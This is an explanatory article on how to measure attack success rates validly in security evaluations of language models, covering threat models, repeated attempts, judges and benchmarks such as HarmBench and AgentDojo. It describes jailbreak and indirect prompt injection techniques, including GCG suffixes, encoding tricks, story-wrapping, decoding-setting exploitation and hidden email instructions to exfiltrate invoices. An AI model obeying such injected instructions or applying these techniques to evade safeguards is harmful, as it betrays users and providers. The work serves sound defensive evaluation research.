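# Validity in security evaluations of language models: random outputs, fixed prompt sets and deployed systems

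## What a security evaluation measures and what makes it valid

In a security evaluation of a language model, evaluators attack the model, or a product built on it, and count how often the attacks work. A language model is a program that generates text in reply to an input, called a prompt. The companies that make the models forbid certain uses, and the companies that build products on them, such as chatbots, coding tools and email assistants, add their own rules. Evaluators want to know how well those rules hold when somebody tries to get around them. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that a judge marked as successful.

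Developers and researchers use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new defence works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the rates often don't support such conclusions. They question the rates' validity, a concept that psychologists and education researchers developed decades ago.

### How a test runs

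The evaluator starts with a list of goals and writes each one as a plain request for something the system ought to refuse. An attack turns the plain request into a different prompt, for instance by adding a sentence at the end, or by putting the request into Base64, a scheme that rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. The new prompt goes to the target system, meaning the model under attack together with its settings, instructions, tools and filters. The system returns a response. A judge (a person, a word-matching rule or a second language model) then marks the response 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the average of the marks is the attack success rate. In notation close to that of Chouldechova and colleagues:

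$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i);\phi);\,P_i\big)$$

Here *P<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th plain request, *τ* the attack that rewrites it, *L* the target system, *φ* its settings and *J* the judge. The judge compares the response with the plain request because the evaluation measures whether the attacker got what they wanted. With 50 requests, one attempt at each and 9 marks of 1, the rate is 18%. This rate describes the whole chain, so it can change if the evaluator swaps the judge or adds a filter, even when the model stays the same.

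The rate can also move when nobody changes anything, because most systems generate text partly at random. A model builds its response out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token accordingly, adds it to the text and starts again. The temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is: a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*z/T*</sup>. Suppose a reply can only begin with "Sorry" or "Sure", and "Sorry" scores 2 points higher. At a temperature of 1 the odds are *e*², or about 7.4 to 1, so the reply opens with "Sure" roughly 12% of the time. At 0.5 that falls to about 2%, and at 2 it rises to about 27%. At zero the model simply takes the likeliest token. The opening word often settles whether the rest of the reply refuses or complies, so the same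 prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next. (Temperature is not the only cause of varying outputs.)

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

Most of the evaluations discussed here concern two kinds of attack, which differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. For example, suppose a recipe website tells its assistant to discuss only cooking, and a user gets it to write a limerick about football by asking for a "recipe in verse". This harms nobody, but it is still a jailbreak because the user has got the model to do something its provider forbids.

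In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in data that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. The model may follow them because it receives the data and the user's request as one stream of text. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* mentions a mild case in which a research group used the technique to make Bing's chatbot deny that Albert Einstein had won the Nobel Prize. The formula above still applies, with the attacker's instruction as the plain request and the email or page that conceals it as the attack.

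Writers use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in an early edition of its taxonomy of attacks, classified jailbreaking as "direct prompt injection". The software developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called that a misclassification. Two reports that both give a rate for "prompt injection" may therefore have tested different things, so readers should check how each one uses the term.

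### From a count to a claim

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new jailbreak method succeeds 65% of the time, against 40% for an older one. Saying that the new method succeeded more often in this experiment is a description, which is not in dispute. Saying that it would also succeed more often on other prompts is an inference. Saying that it is the better method is an evaluation, which also assumes that the success rate captures what "better" should mean. Validity concerns the inference and the evaluation.

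In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) define validity as the approximate truth of an inference, not a property of a test or method. They recall Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that Hans was picking up unintended cues from the people around him about when to start and stop. Hans did tap out the right answers, but the inference that he could calculate was wrong. Similarly, a 65% success rate can support one claim about a model but not another, so calling a benchmark "valid" without naming the claim is at best shorthand.

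Researchers who study experiments usually sort the ways of going wrong into four kinds.

**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The term came from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which tried between 1950 and 1954 to specify what to investigate before publishing a psychological test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, gave the idea its classic statement in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They define a construct as a postulated attribute that test performance is supposed to reflect, and say that construct validity becomes an issue whenever no external measure fully defines that attribute.

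In their invented example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, it might instead measure academic ambition. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. No single correlation settles the question, but together they make the ambition explanation hard to defend.

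"Resistance to prompt injection" is a construct in this sense. The evaluator cannot observe it directly and sees only a one or a zero for each test, depending on whether the model carried out the hidden instruction. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes two ways such scores can mislead. The test can be too narrow for its construct, as when every hidden instruction is in English and sits at the bottom of the email. The scores can also reflect something other than the construct. A model too weak to carry out the hidden instruction gets the same zero as a model that recognised the instruction and ignored it. Defining the construct precisely does not make the test valid. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one could precisely define unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus".

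**Internal validity** is the degree to which an observed difference has the cause claimed for it. Campbell distinguished it from external validity in 1957. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963), a guide to experiments on teaching, calls internal validity the minimum needed to interpret any experiment. If a firm installs a filter against injections and its attack success rate drops from 14% to 8%, the filter may have caused none of the drop if the provider updated the model in the same week or the evaluator switched judges between the two tests. Campbell and Stanley call the first hazard "history" and the second "instrumentation".

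**External validity** is the degree to which a result holds beyond what the evaluator tested. Campbell and Stanley asked which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalises to, and doubted that anyone could ever answer this completely. They also warned that internal and external validity often conflict. An evaluator who freezes the model version, the mailbox and the tools can establish what the filter does, but this makes the test assistant less like the one employees use.

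Cook and Campbell added **statistical conclusion validity** in 1979, when they expanded the two kinds of validity into four. It concerns whether treatment and outcome vary together, and how strongly, which is a separate question from whether one causes the other. When two models have different success rates, the difference may be due to chance alone.

Shadish and colleagues later widened two of the definitions. Construct validity now also covers the labels for people and settings, so a label like "a realistic office environment" needs as much justification as "resistance" does. They define external validity as whether a cause-and-effect relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and measurements. AI researchers tend to use the term more loosely. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies it to whether any evaluation result generalises across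 environments or settings. The looser sense suits security evaluations because many of them report a single rate with no comparison.

In *Threats to Validity in Empirical Software Security Research*, Cruzes and ben Othmane apply the four kinds of validity to studies of secure software. They observe that researchers often consider threats to validity only as limitations to discuss after the work is over, when doing so can no longer change much, and they recommend considering them at the design stage. The same advice applies to security evaluations of language models, since no later analysis can recover which version of a model was tested if nobody wrote it down.

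### Reliability, and a dispute over words

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) put reliability and validity at two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. An evaluator who reruns the same prompts with the same judge and gets the same rate has shown reliability. If a second team using its own attacks and expert judges ranks the models in the same order, that is some evidence of validity.

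The distinction matters in practice. Suppose 24 of 200 attacks typically succeed, but the judge misses half of the successes. The evaluator will count about 12 in each run. Repeating the evaluation a hundred times would shrink the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about 12 instead of 24.

Scholars disagree on how these terms fit together. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, held that construct validity is the only type of validity and that the rest are facets of it. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity*, required only that the attribute exists and that variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes, so a test can be valid but unreliable. Newton and Shaw (2015), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word ‘validity’*, describe the disagreement as a standoff. Salaudeen and colleagues, writing about AI, do not treat all validity as construct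 validity. Evaluators have a good practical reason to side with them, because different problems need different remedies. Adding runs won't correct a bad judge, and an outdated set of attacks remains a problem even when the judge is perfect.

### Two models for an email assistant

A firm wants an assistant that reads its employees' incoming email, summarises it, and drafts or sends replies. It has to choose between two models, A and B. Its evaluator prepares 200 test emails and hides an instruction in each, for example to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The evaluator sends each email once to an assistant running on A and once to an assistant running on B. The attack succeeds 12 times against A (6%) and 20 times against B (10%).

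It is tempting to report that A is safer and stop there. But the two numbers leave a good deal open:

1. What counted as a success? The assistant might have sent the invoice, drafted the message and waited for approval, or only mentioned the instruction in its summary.
2. What is each rate an estimate of, and does a real attacker get one try or fifty?
3. Where did the 200 emails come from? They could be 200 separate ideas or five ideas with the names changed.
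4. Would the same 400 runs, repeated tomorrow, give 12 and 20 again?
5. Could two equally resistant models produce a gap of eight successes by luck? Did A and B fail on the same emails?
6. How often did the judge err, and did it err equally for both models?
7. Did A and B run with the same instructions, tools, filters and temperature?
8. Did A disregard the hidden instructions, or did it try to follow them and bungle the job?
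9. How would A fare against an attacker who had studied it, instead of one who wrote all the emails beforehand?
10. Does the ranking survive in real mailboxes, with long threads and attachments, and after the provider's next update?

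## Stating what is measured: threat model, success criterion and number of attempts

The firm choosing an email assistant has two numbers, 6% for model A and 10% for model B. Before comparing them, it has to say what they estimate: which attackers it worries about, what counts as a successful attack, and how many attempts the attackers get. Evaluators often skip this step. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that many studies go straight from an undefined word such as "safety" to a list of prompts and a judge. Readers of such studies learn how the measurement was done without learning what it was meant to measure.

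### From a vague concept to a number

Chouldechova and colleagues adapt a scheme by the political scientists Adcock and Collier, who divide measurement into four levels. The top level is a loose idea that people understand differently, such as "the assistant is safe to use on company email". The evaluator replaces this idea with a precise definition, builds a test to fit the definition, and runs it to get a number.

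An evaluation can go wrong in how it defines a successful attack or in how it detects one. Suppose the firm defines a successful attack as one that makes the assistant send something to an outside address. An attacker who gets the assistant to delete a contract has done real damage that the definition leaves out. More test emails or a better judge won't close this conceptual gap, because the problem lies in the definition. If the definition is fine but the judge looks only at the "To" line and misses blind copies, the result is measurement error, which the firm can correct by fixing the judge.

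### The threat model

In computer security, a threat model specifies what attackers want, know and control, and what resources they have. Chouldechova and colleagues make this precise enough to define a rate by using a success criterion *s*, a goal distribution 𝒟 and a set of conditions 𝒞. The criterion is the verdict that a perfectly informed expert would give on each response. The distribution describes what attackers ask for and how often. The conditions cover everything else that limits the attack, such as access, information and resources.

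The firm might write its threat model like this. An attack succeeds if the assistant sends company data to an outside address without an employee's approval. Attackers want invoices, passwords and customer lists, in about the proportions that the firm's security team sees in ordinary phishing. They can send email but can't read the assistant's instructions or see its replies. Each attacker gets one email through before somebody notices.

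Writing down the success criterion can change the result. Under this criterion, a draft that waits for approval is not a success. If 8 of the 20 successes against B were only drafts, and all 12 against A were messages that were sent, both models have the same success rate of 6%.

With the threat model fixed, the evaluator can state the estimand, which is the exact quantity in the world that the measured rate should estimate. For a single attempt per goal it is

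$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(\tau(P));\,P) = 1\,\big]$$

This is the probability that an attack truly succeeds when its goal *P* is drawn at random from 𝒟. As before, *L* is the target system and *τ* is the attack. The test uses a finite list of prompts in place of 𝒟 and the judge *J* in place of *s*, so the firm sees only *J*, even though it cares about *s*.

Comparing two rates is useful only if their estimands, the quantities they are meant to measure, are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues call this requirement conceptual coherence, and they also require each rate to be a valid measurement of its own estimand. They liken a failure of conceptual coherence to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but they would still measure survival over different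 periods.

The measured success rate of prompt injection can vary greatly with the test conditions. VentureBeat describes the document that Anthropic published in February 2026 with its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. An injection rate for the model should therefore be reported with the environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

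The goal distribution can also distort comparisons between topics. Some studies report that a model is more vulnerable on adult content, for example, than on crime. Unless the requests are matched for difficulty, the difference may come from the requests rather than the model. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison if the requests in each category reflect what real users ask of a deployed system. The results then show how often the system misbehaves in practice, but not that it is inherently weaker in one area.

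### Goals, attempts and the best of several attacks

Most papers report "attack success rate" as a share of goals, although the phrase suggests a share of attacks. An evaluator who tries each of 50 goals 100 times, and succeeds exactly once with each, can report success on 100% of goals or 1% of attempts.

When there are several attacks, the evaluator also has to decide how to combine their results. If three prompt templates are tried on ten goals, and each succeeds on three goals where the other two fail, the best single template has a success rate of 30%, but at least one template succeeds on 90% of the goals. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using the same name, "Top-1", for both quantities. They also separate rates by whether the attacker developed the attack on the test goals or on other goals. Picking the best template on the same goals used to calculate the reported rate inflates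 that rate, since some of the template's lead will be luck.

Many attacks also have adjustable settings, such as the number of conversation rounds or worked examples. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) objects to reporting only the best configuration, because a defender can't tell how typical that result is or which other successful variants exist. The best result matters more if attackers can test configurations in private first, but attackers who have to guess will do about as well as the average.

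### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails can simply try again. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt with a given prompt succeeds, and assume that attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Different prompts have different chances, so the *k*-attempt rate for *n* prompts is the average:

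$$R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Researchers who study code generation call the same quantity pass@*k*.

An evaluator who averages the chances before applying the formula will usually get too high a number. Consider two models that both have a one-attempt rate of 6%. Against the first, every prompt succeeds 6% of the time, so the 25-attempt rate is 1 − 0.94<sup>25</sup>, or 79%. Against the second, 6% of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, so repetition doesn't help the attacker and the 25-attempt rate is still 6%. The table adds two cases in between.

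| How the 6% comes about | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 6% of the time | 6% | 27% | 79% | 99.8% |
| 60% of prompts succeed 10% of the time, the rest never | 6% | 25% | 56% | 60% |
| 12% of prompts succeed half the time, the rest never | 6% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 6% of prompts always succeed, the rest never | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

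For a given one-attempt rate, the 25-attempt rate is highest when all prompts have the same chance of success, as in the top row, and lowest when each prompt either always or never succeeds, as in the bottom row. A one-attempt rate of 6% is therefore compatible with any 25-attempt rate from 6% to 79%.

Real results tend to fall between the extremes. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, with strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. That assumption looks tolerable at ten attempts but is badly wrong at 100. Either some attacks had far lower chances than others, or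 the attempts were not independent.

### 392 attempts against one

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which two attacks had different values of *k*. In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed generation exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the temperature and other decoding settings. They compared it with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when the attacker adds it to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported success rates of 0.89 for generation exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

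Generation exploitation sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. GCG refined the added string over 500 steps and then sampled one response. Even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced along the way. The 0.89 success rate may still be a fair estimate of what an attacker can do with hundreds of samples and control over the settings, but it isn't evidence that generation exploitation is the better method.

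Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some decoding settings make models more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2. On the 13B model, the one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the 49-attempt rate rose with temperature.

Both can be true because a higher temperature spreads successes across more requests. Many requests that had often succeeded did so less often, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. Imagine ten requests, of which two always succeed and eight never do. At a higher temperature, the two succeed 60% of the time and the eight succeed 10% of the time. The one-attempt rate is 20% in both cases, but the 49-attempt rate rises from 20% to over 99%. Most of the apparent effect of the settings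 therefore came from allowing many attempts, but not all of it, because the one-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature on the smaller 7B model.

Chu and colleagues evaluated 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They counted a method as successful on a goal if any of roughly 50 tries worked, but they tried their baseline, the plain request, only once per goal. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried the plain request 50 times per goal on Llama 2 7B Chat, at a temperature of 2, it succeeded on 83% of the goals. The best of the 17 methods had succeeded on 88% with that model, and most had succeeded on less than 60%.

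The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, and some of the requests were hardly harmful to begin with, so this doesn't prove that the sophisticated methods are useless. But it does mean that anyone who gives a new jailbreak 50 tries should show that it works better than making the plain request 50 times. The models in these experiments date from 2023, so the rates matter little now, but the arithmetic applies to any system whose outputs are random.

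A later study, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the number of attempts allowed can determine which attack scores higher. It tested two attacks on Vicuna 7B, another small open model. One repeatedly rephrases the request, and reached 64% of the goals. The other, DeepInception, wraps the request in a science-fiction story, and reached 32%. However, the rephrasing attack had up to 25 responses per goal, while DeepInception had one. With at most five each, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rephrasing attack fell to 16%. The new limit also cut the rephrasing attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The figures are also approximate, because the study used only 50 goals and did not repeat the full experiment.

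Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B each of the 50 plain requests 100 times, at their software's default temperature. None of the requests had succeeded on a single try, but half succeeded within 100 tries, according to a judge model with detailed scoring instructions. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes.

### Predicting the rate for many attempts

Testing large values of *k* takes many attempts. A 1,000-attempt rate for 159 goals requires 159,000. An evaluator who makes only 100 attempts per goal and puts the observed share of successes into the formula as *p* will underestimate the rate. A goal with a true chance of 0.5% per attempt has a 61% probability of producing no success in 100 attempts. In that case, the evaluator sets *p* to zero and predicts that no attempt will ever succeed, although 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a success.

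Extending a fitted curve works no better. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fitted a line to the success rates for small *k* on logarithmic scales, and it often predicted rates above 100%. The points used to fit such a line all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and the curve may bend differently at small *k* than at large *k*. An unbiased estimator can be used without fitting a curve, but it requires at least *k* samples per prompt, which the evaluator was trying to avoid.

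Kazdan and colleagues instead model how the chances vary from prompt to prompt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same idea to jailbreaks. They assume that the per-prompt chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β* (this *α* has nothing to do with the estimand above). The method has three steps:

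1. Make *n* attempts on each goal and count the successes.
2. Find the *α* and *β* that make those counts most likely. Because the calculation uses the counts, a goal with no successes in 100 attempts can still have a small chance.
3. Extrapolate to a larger number of attempts, *N*, with

$$1 - R_N \approx (1 - R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, suppose 100 attempts reach 60% of the goals and the fitted *α* is 0.3. The unreached share is 40%. Multiplying it by (100/1,000)<sup>0.3</sup>, which is 0.5, gives 20%, so the predicted success rate at 1,000 attempts is 80%. Another tenfold increase in attempts would halve the unreached share again.

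The failure probability for any one prompt shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts *k*, but the average across prompts falls much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why. Easy prompts succeed within the first few attempts, leaving those whose chance of success per attempt is close to zero. The average failure probability then falls as a power of *k*, provided that the distribution of chances near zero itself follows a power law. For large *k*, the average depends almost entirely on how many of these hard prompts there are. Kazdan and colleagues therefore advise using most of the test budget on the hardest prompts, since knowing whether an easy prompt succeeds 25% or 75% of the time adds almost nothing to the prediction.

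Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They collected 10,000 attempts per request to measure the true success rates. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler shortcut. Their largest error was about 6 points, and the errors tended to be underestimates, which make a model look safer than it is.

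They also found an attack ranking that flips. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack by a model trained to write adversarial text beat random scrambling of letters and capitals when each had one attempt. By 15 attempts the scrambling was ahead, and at 1,000 it had reached 93% of the goals, against 75% for the trained attacker. The fitted *α* was 0.37 for the scrambling and 0.16 for the trained attacker, and a larger *α* means that the unreached share shrinks faster. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small *α* means rapid growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

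The method makes some strong assumptions. The beta distribution has to fit, and in Feng and colleagues' own checks it did so for 9 of the 12 combinations. The others tended to have more requests that almost always or almost never succeeded than the distribution predicts. A plain beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds. If a filter blocks some requests outright, the true success rate levels off below 100%, and Feng and colleagues offer an extension that includes a separate share of requests that never succeed. The fitted values apply only to one attack, target, judge and set of requests, so changing any of these requires a new fit.

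Independence is harder to defend. Kazdan and colleagues say that their method excludes attackers who read each refusal and adjust the next prompt. For such an attacker, *p* can rise from one attempt to the next, and a prediction that assumes independent attempts could be much too low. Kazdan and colleagues also tested predictions only up to 1,000 attempts, and they note that large developers have to worry about numbers several orders of magnitude higher.

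### When every attempt has to succeed

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) make the opposite complaint, that a single lucky success shouldn't count as a jailbreak. They describe jailbreak prompts that worked in only 5 of 10 consecutive attempts, although the attack that produced them had a published success rate of 80%. Under their measure, a prompt counts only if all *k* attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. A prompt that works 90% of the time would then pass a ten-attempt test only about 35% of the time.

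Monteuuis and colleagues found that requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. This drop reflects inconsistency in the judge's verdicts rather than in the target models, because the test repeated the judge's verdict and the drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero. A separate setting repeats the attack on the target while the attacker is still selecting prompts, which does screen out prompts that worked by luck.

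The all-attempts measure suits an attacker who needs reliability, such as someone who sells jailbreak prompts. It is a poor guide for an attacker who needs only one success. In the top row of the table above, where every prompt succeeds 6% of the time, a vendor could truthfully publish either the chance of 25 successes in a row, which is practically zero, or the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts, which is 79%.

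### Matching the number of attempts to the attacker

No single value of *k*, the number of attempts, is correct for every evaluation. The value is part of the threat model, and the evaluator has to justify it by the resources each attempt takes and what happens after one fails.

An attacker who sends one email each to 10,000 people only needs the one-attempt rate. At 6% they can expect about 600 successes, whichever row of the table describes the assistant. The one-attempt rate is also enough for an attacker who switches to a new random goal after each failure and would accept any of them. Feng and colleagues show that this attacker's chance of at least one success depends only on the average rate, so with 25 attempts it is 79% in every row. The rows differ for an attacker who wants one particular thing, such as one executive's password, and keeps trying for it. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026),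 a paper on solving problems by repeated sampling, links the two situations by converting *k*-attempt rates into the number of problems a model solves for a given total cost.

Lockouts put a ceiling on *k*. If a provider suspends an account after five flagged requests, the attacker gets five attempts multiplied by the number of accounts they can open. Detection can also be a matter of chance. Let *d* be the probability that a failed attempt gets the attacker caught and shut out. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

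$$\frac{p}{p + d - pd}$$

With *p* at 6% and no detection, an attacker who keeps trying always succeeds eventually. If each failure carries a 10% risk of being caught, the chance of eventual success drops to 39%, and at a 50% risk it drops to 11%. A firm that notices half of the failed injections may gain more from acting on them than from switching to a model with a slightly lower one-attempt success rate. A benchmark that lets the attacker try 100 times without consequences does not measure the effect of detection.

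None of this restrains an attacker who can download the model. They can run as many attempts as their hardware allows, and no provider will see them. Counting responses is also misleading here. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps with 512 candidate strings per step, or up to 128,000 candidates per goal, but sampled only one response at the end, so this would count as one attempt. They recommend reporting success as a curve over several budgets, together with the stopping rule and any calls to other models. Feng and colleagues suggest reporting how many attempts it takes to reach a given share of goals. In one case, they predicted from 200 attempts per goal that reaching 95% of goals would take 466, and the true figure was 484.

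If the firm can't decide between one attempt and 25, it should report both. One model may look better than another at one attempt and worse at 25, and the choice between them then depends on which attacker the firm expects.

### When no rate is needed

Security testers may object that red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its flaws, doesn't need a goal distribution, because a tester who gets the assistant to forward an invoice has already found something to fix. Chouldechova and colleagues agree. They say that their argument applies when people use success rates to compare systems or attacks, and that red teaming often serves as an existence proof instead. One success is enough to refute the claim that an attack never works.

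Even a single success needs a criterion, though, or the tester and the developer will argue about whether a draft counts. Once the developer has patched the flaw, somebody will ask whether the assistant is now safer. Another afternoon of attacks that finds nothing is weak evidence by itself that it is. If the original attack worked 6% of the time, there is a 54% chance that ten new attempts would all fail even on an unpatched system.

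## Choosing the prompts and attacks

The success rates of 6% and 10% show how models A and B handled 200 test emails that the firm's evaluator wrote, but the firm cares about the emails that attackers will send. The test emails can represent those if the evaluator sampled their goals from the threat model's goal distribution, for example by picking intercepted phishing emails at random and turning each one's request into a hidden instruction. If the evaluator wrote down whatever came to mind, nobody can say what the set represents, and writing another 200 the same way wouldn't help.

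Few test designers sample at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are published test sets for language models. The review began with 46,114 conference articles, and 29 experts read those that passed screening. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Designers took all their test items from readily available data in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and some of their items in another 27.0%. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

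Convenient test items can be subtly misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam written for students without calculators. Its numbers are easy to work with, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles awkward ones. Their review covers benchmarks in general, not only security tests, and excludes those that companies publish outside the main conferences. Reviewers who coded the same article reached only moderate agreement.

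A fixed set is still useful because it is easy to rerun and makes results comparable. If the success rate of attacks on model A rises from 6% to 15% on the same emails after an update, the emails can't be the reason. Teams that use the same set can also compare their results with each other. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine different test setups in earlier papers on automated attacks, and changing the permitted response length alone could shift the success rate by up to 30%. They ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences under one setup, which let them show something that papers with different prompts and settings could not, that no attack worked well against every model and no model resisted every attack.

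### Three widely used sets

AdvBench is a list of 520 harmful requests that appeared in 2023 together with the GCG attack. Many later test sets borrow from it.

HarmBench contains 510 requests. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4 to summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote requests that they judged would break laws or widely held norms. They dropped requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as asking for encryption code. The final set has 200 plain requests in the style of AdvBench, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of background text and 110 that come with an image. Researchers may use 100 requests to develop attacks and defences, and must keep the other 410 for testing.

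AgentDojo tests indirect prompt injection against agents, which are language models that act through tools over several steps. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 tasks for the user and 27 goals for the attacker, and paired every task with every goal in the same environment:

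$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

A program checks the state of the environment at the end, for instance whether money has left the account. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) counts over 900 combinations. The set is less varied than that total suggests, because the original 629 cases contain only 27 different attacker goals.

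### Requests that break no rule

Some test prompts aren't examples of what the evaluation is meant to test. Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 jailbreak methods, wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate companies' usage policies. When sent once with no attack, these requests were counted as successes 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and up to 94% of the time in some categories. One was a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model may explain under any reasonable reading of the policies.

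Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time, which banned campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They found that one request clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many began with "Can you", so a model could answer yes without producing anything. One was for campaign materials suited to various demographic groups but did not specify that the campaign was political. Llama 3 responded to that request by saying it could help and asking for details. It refused the one request that clearly violated the policy.

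Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce an explicit ban. But only one of the ten requests clearly violated the policy, so most of those successes must have been answers that the policy arguably allowed. Another reader might classify some of the borderline requests differently, but would have to reclassify nearly all of them to support Chu and colleagues' conclusion.

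Whether a prompt belongs in a test set can also depend on what the evaluation is meant to show. HarmBench reports that one person searched the web for answers to 20 random AdvBench requests and found them for half. A provider may still want its model to refuse requests whose answers are online, so they can fairly test whether the model follows the provider's rules. But they are poor evidence of how much danger the model adds, because an attacker could find the answers with a search engine.

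A model can refuse an injected instruction for the wrong reason. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing out a security code. The model may have refused because the goal was harmful, without recognizing that the instruction came from an untrusted source. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, therefore used harmless goals unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a pulse reading when the user had asked the agent to book a tutor. This isolates the model's ability to ignore instructions in data. Measuring how often thefts succeed still requires attacks that attempt theft.

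### Missing kinds of attack

A set can leave out much of what attackers do even if every item in it is good. HarmBench has no attacks in which a third party plants instructions in data, so a low attack success rate on it is not evidence of resistance to prompt injection. AgentDojo tests injection, but not against agents that write code or operate a computer through its screen. It also does not require the attacker to hide the attack from the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) did require this in the public competition they report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

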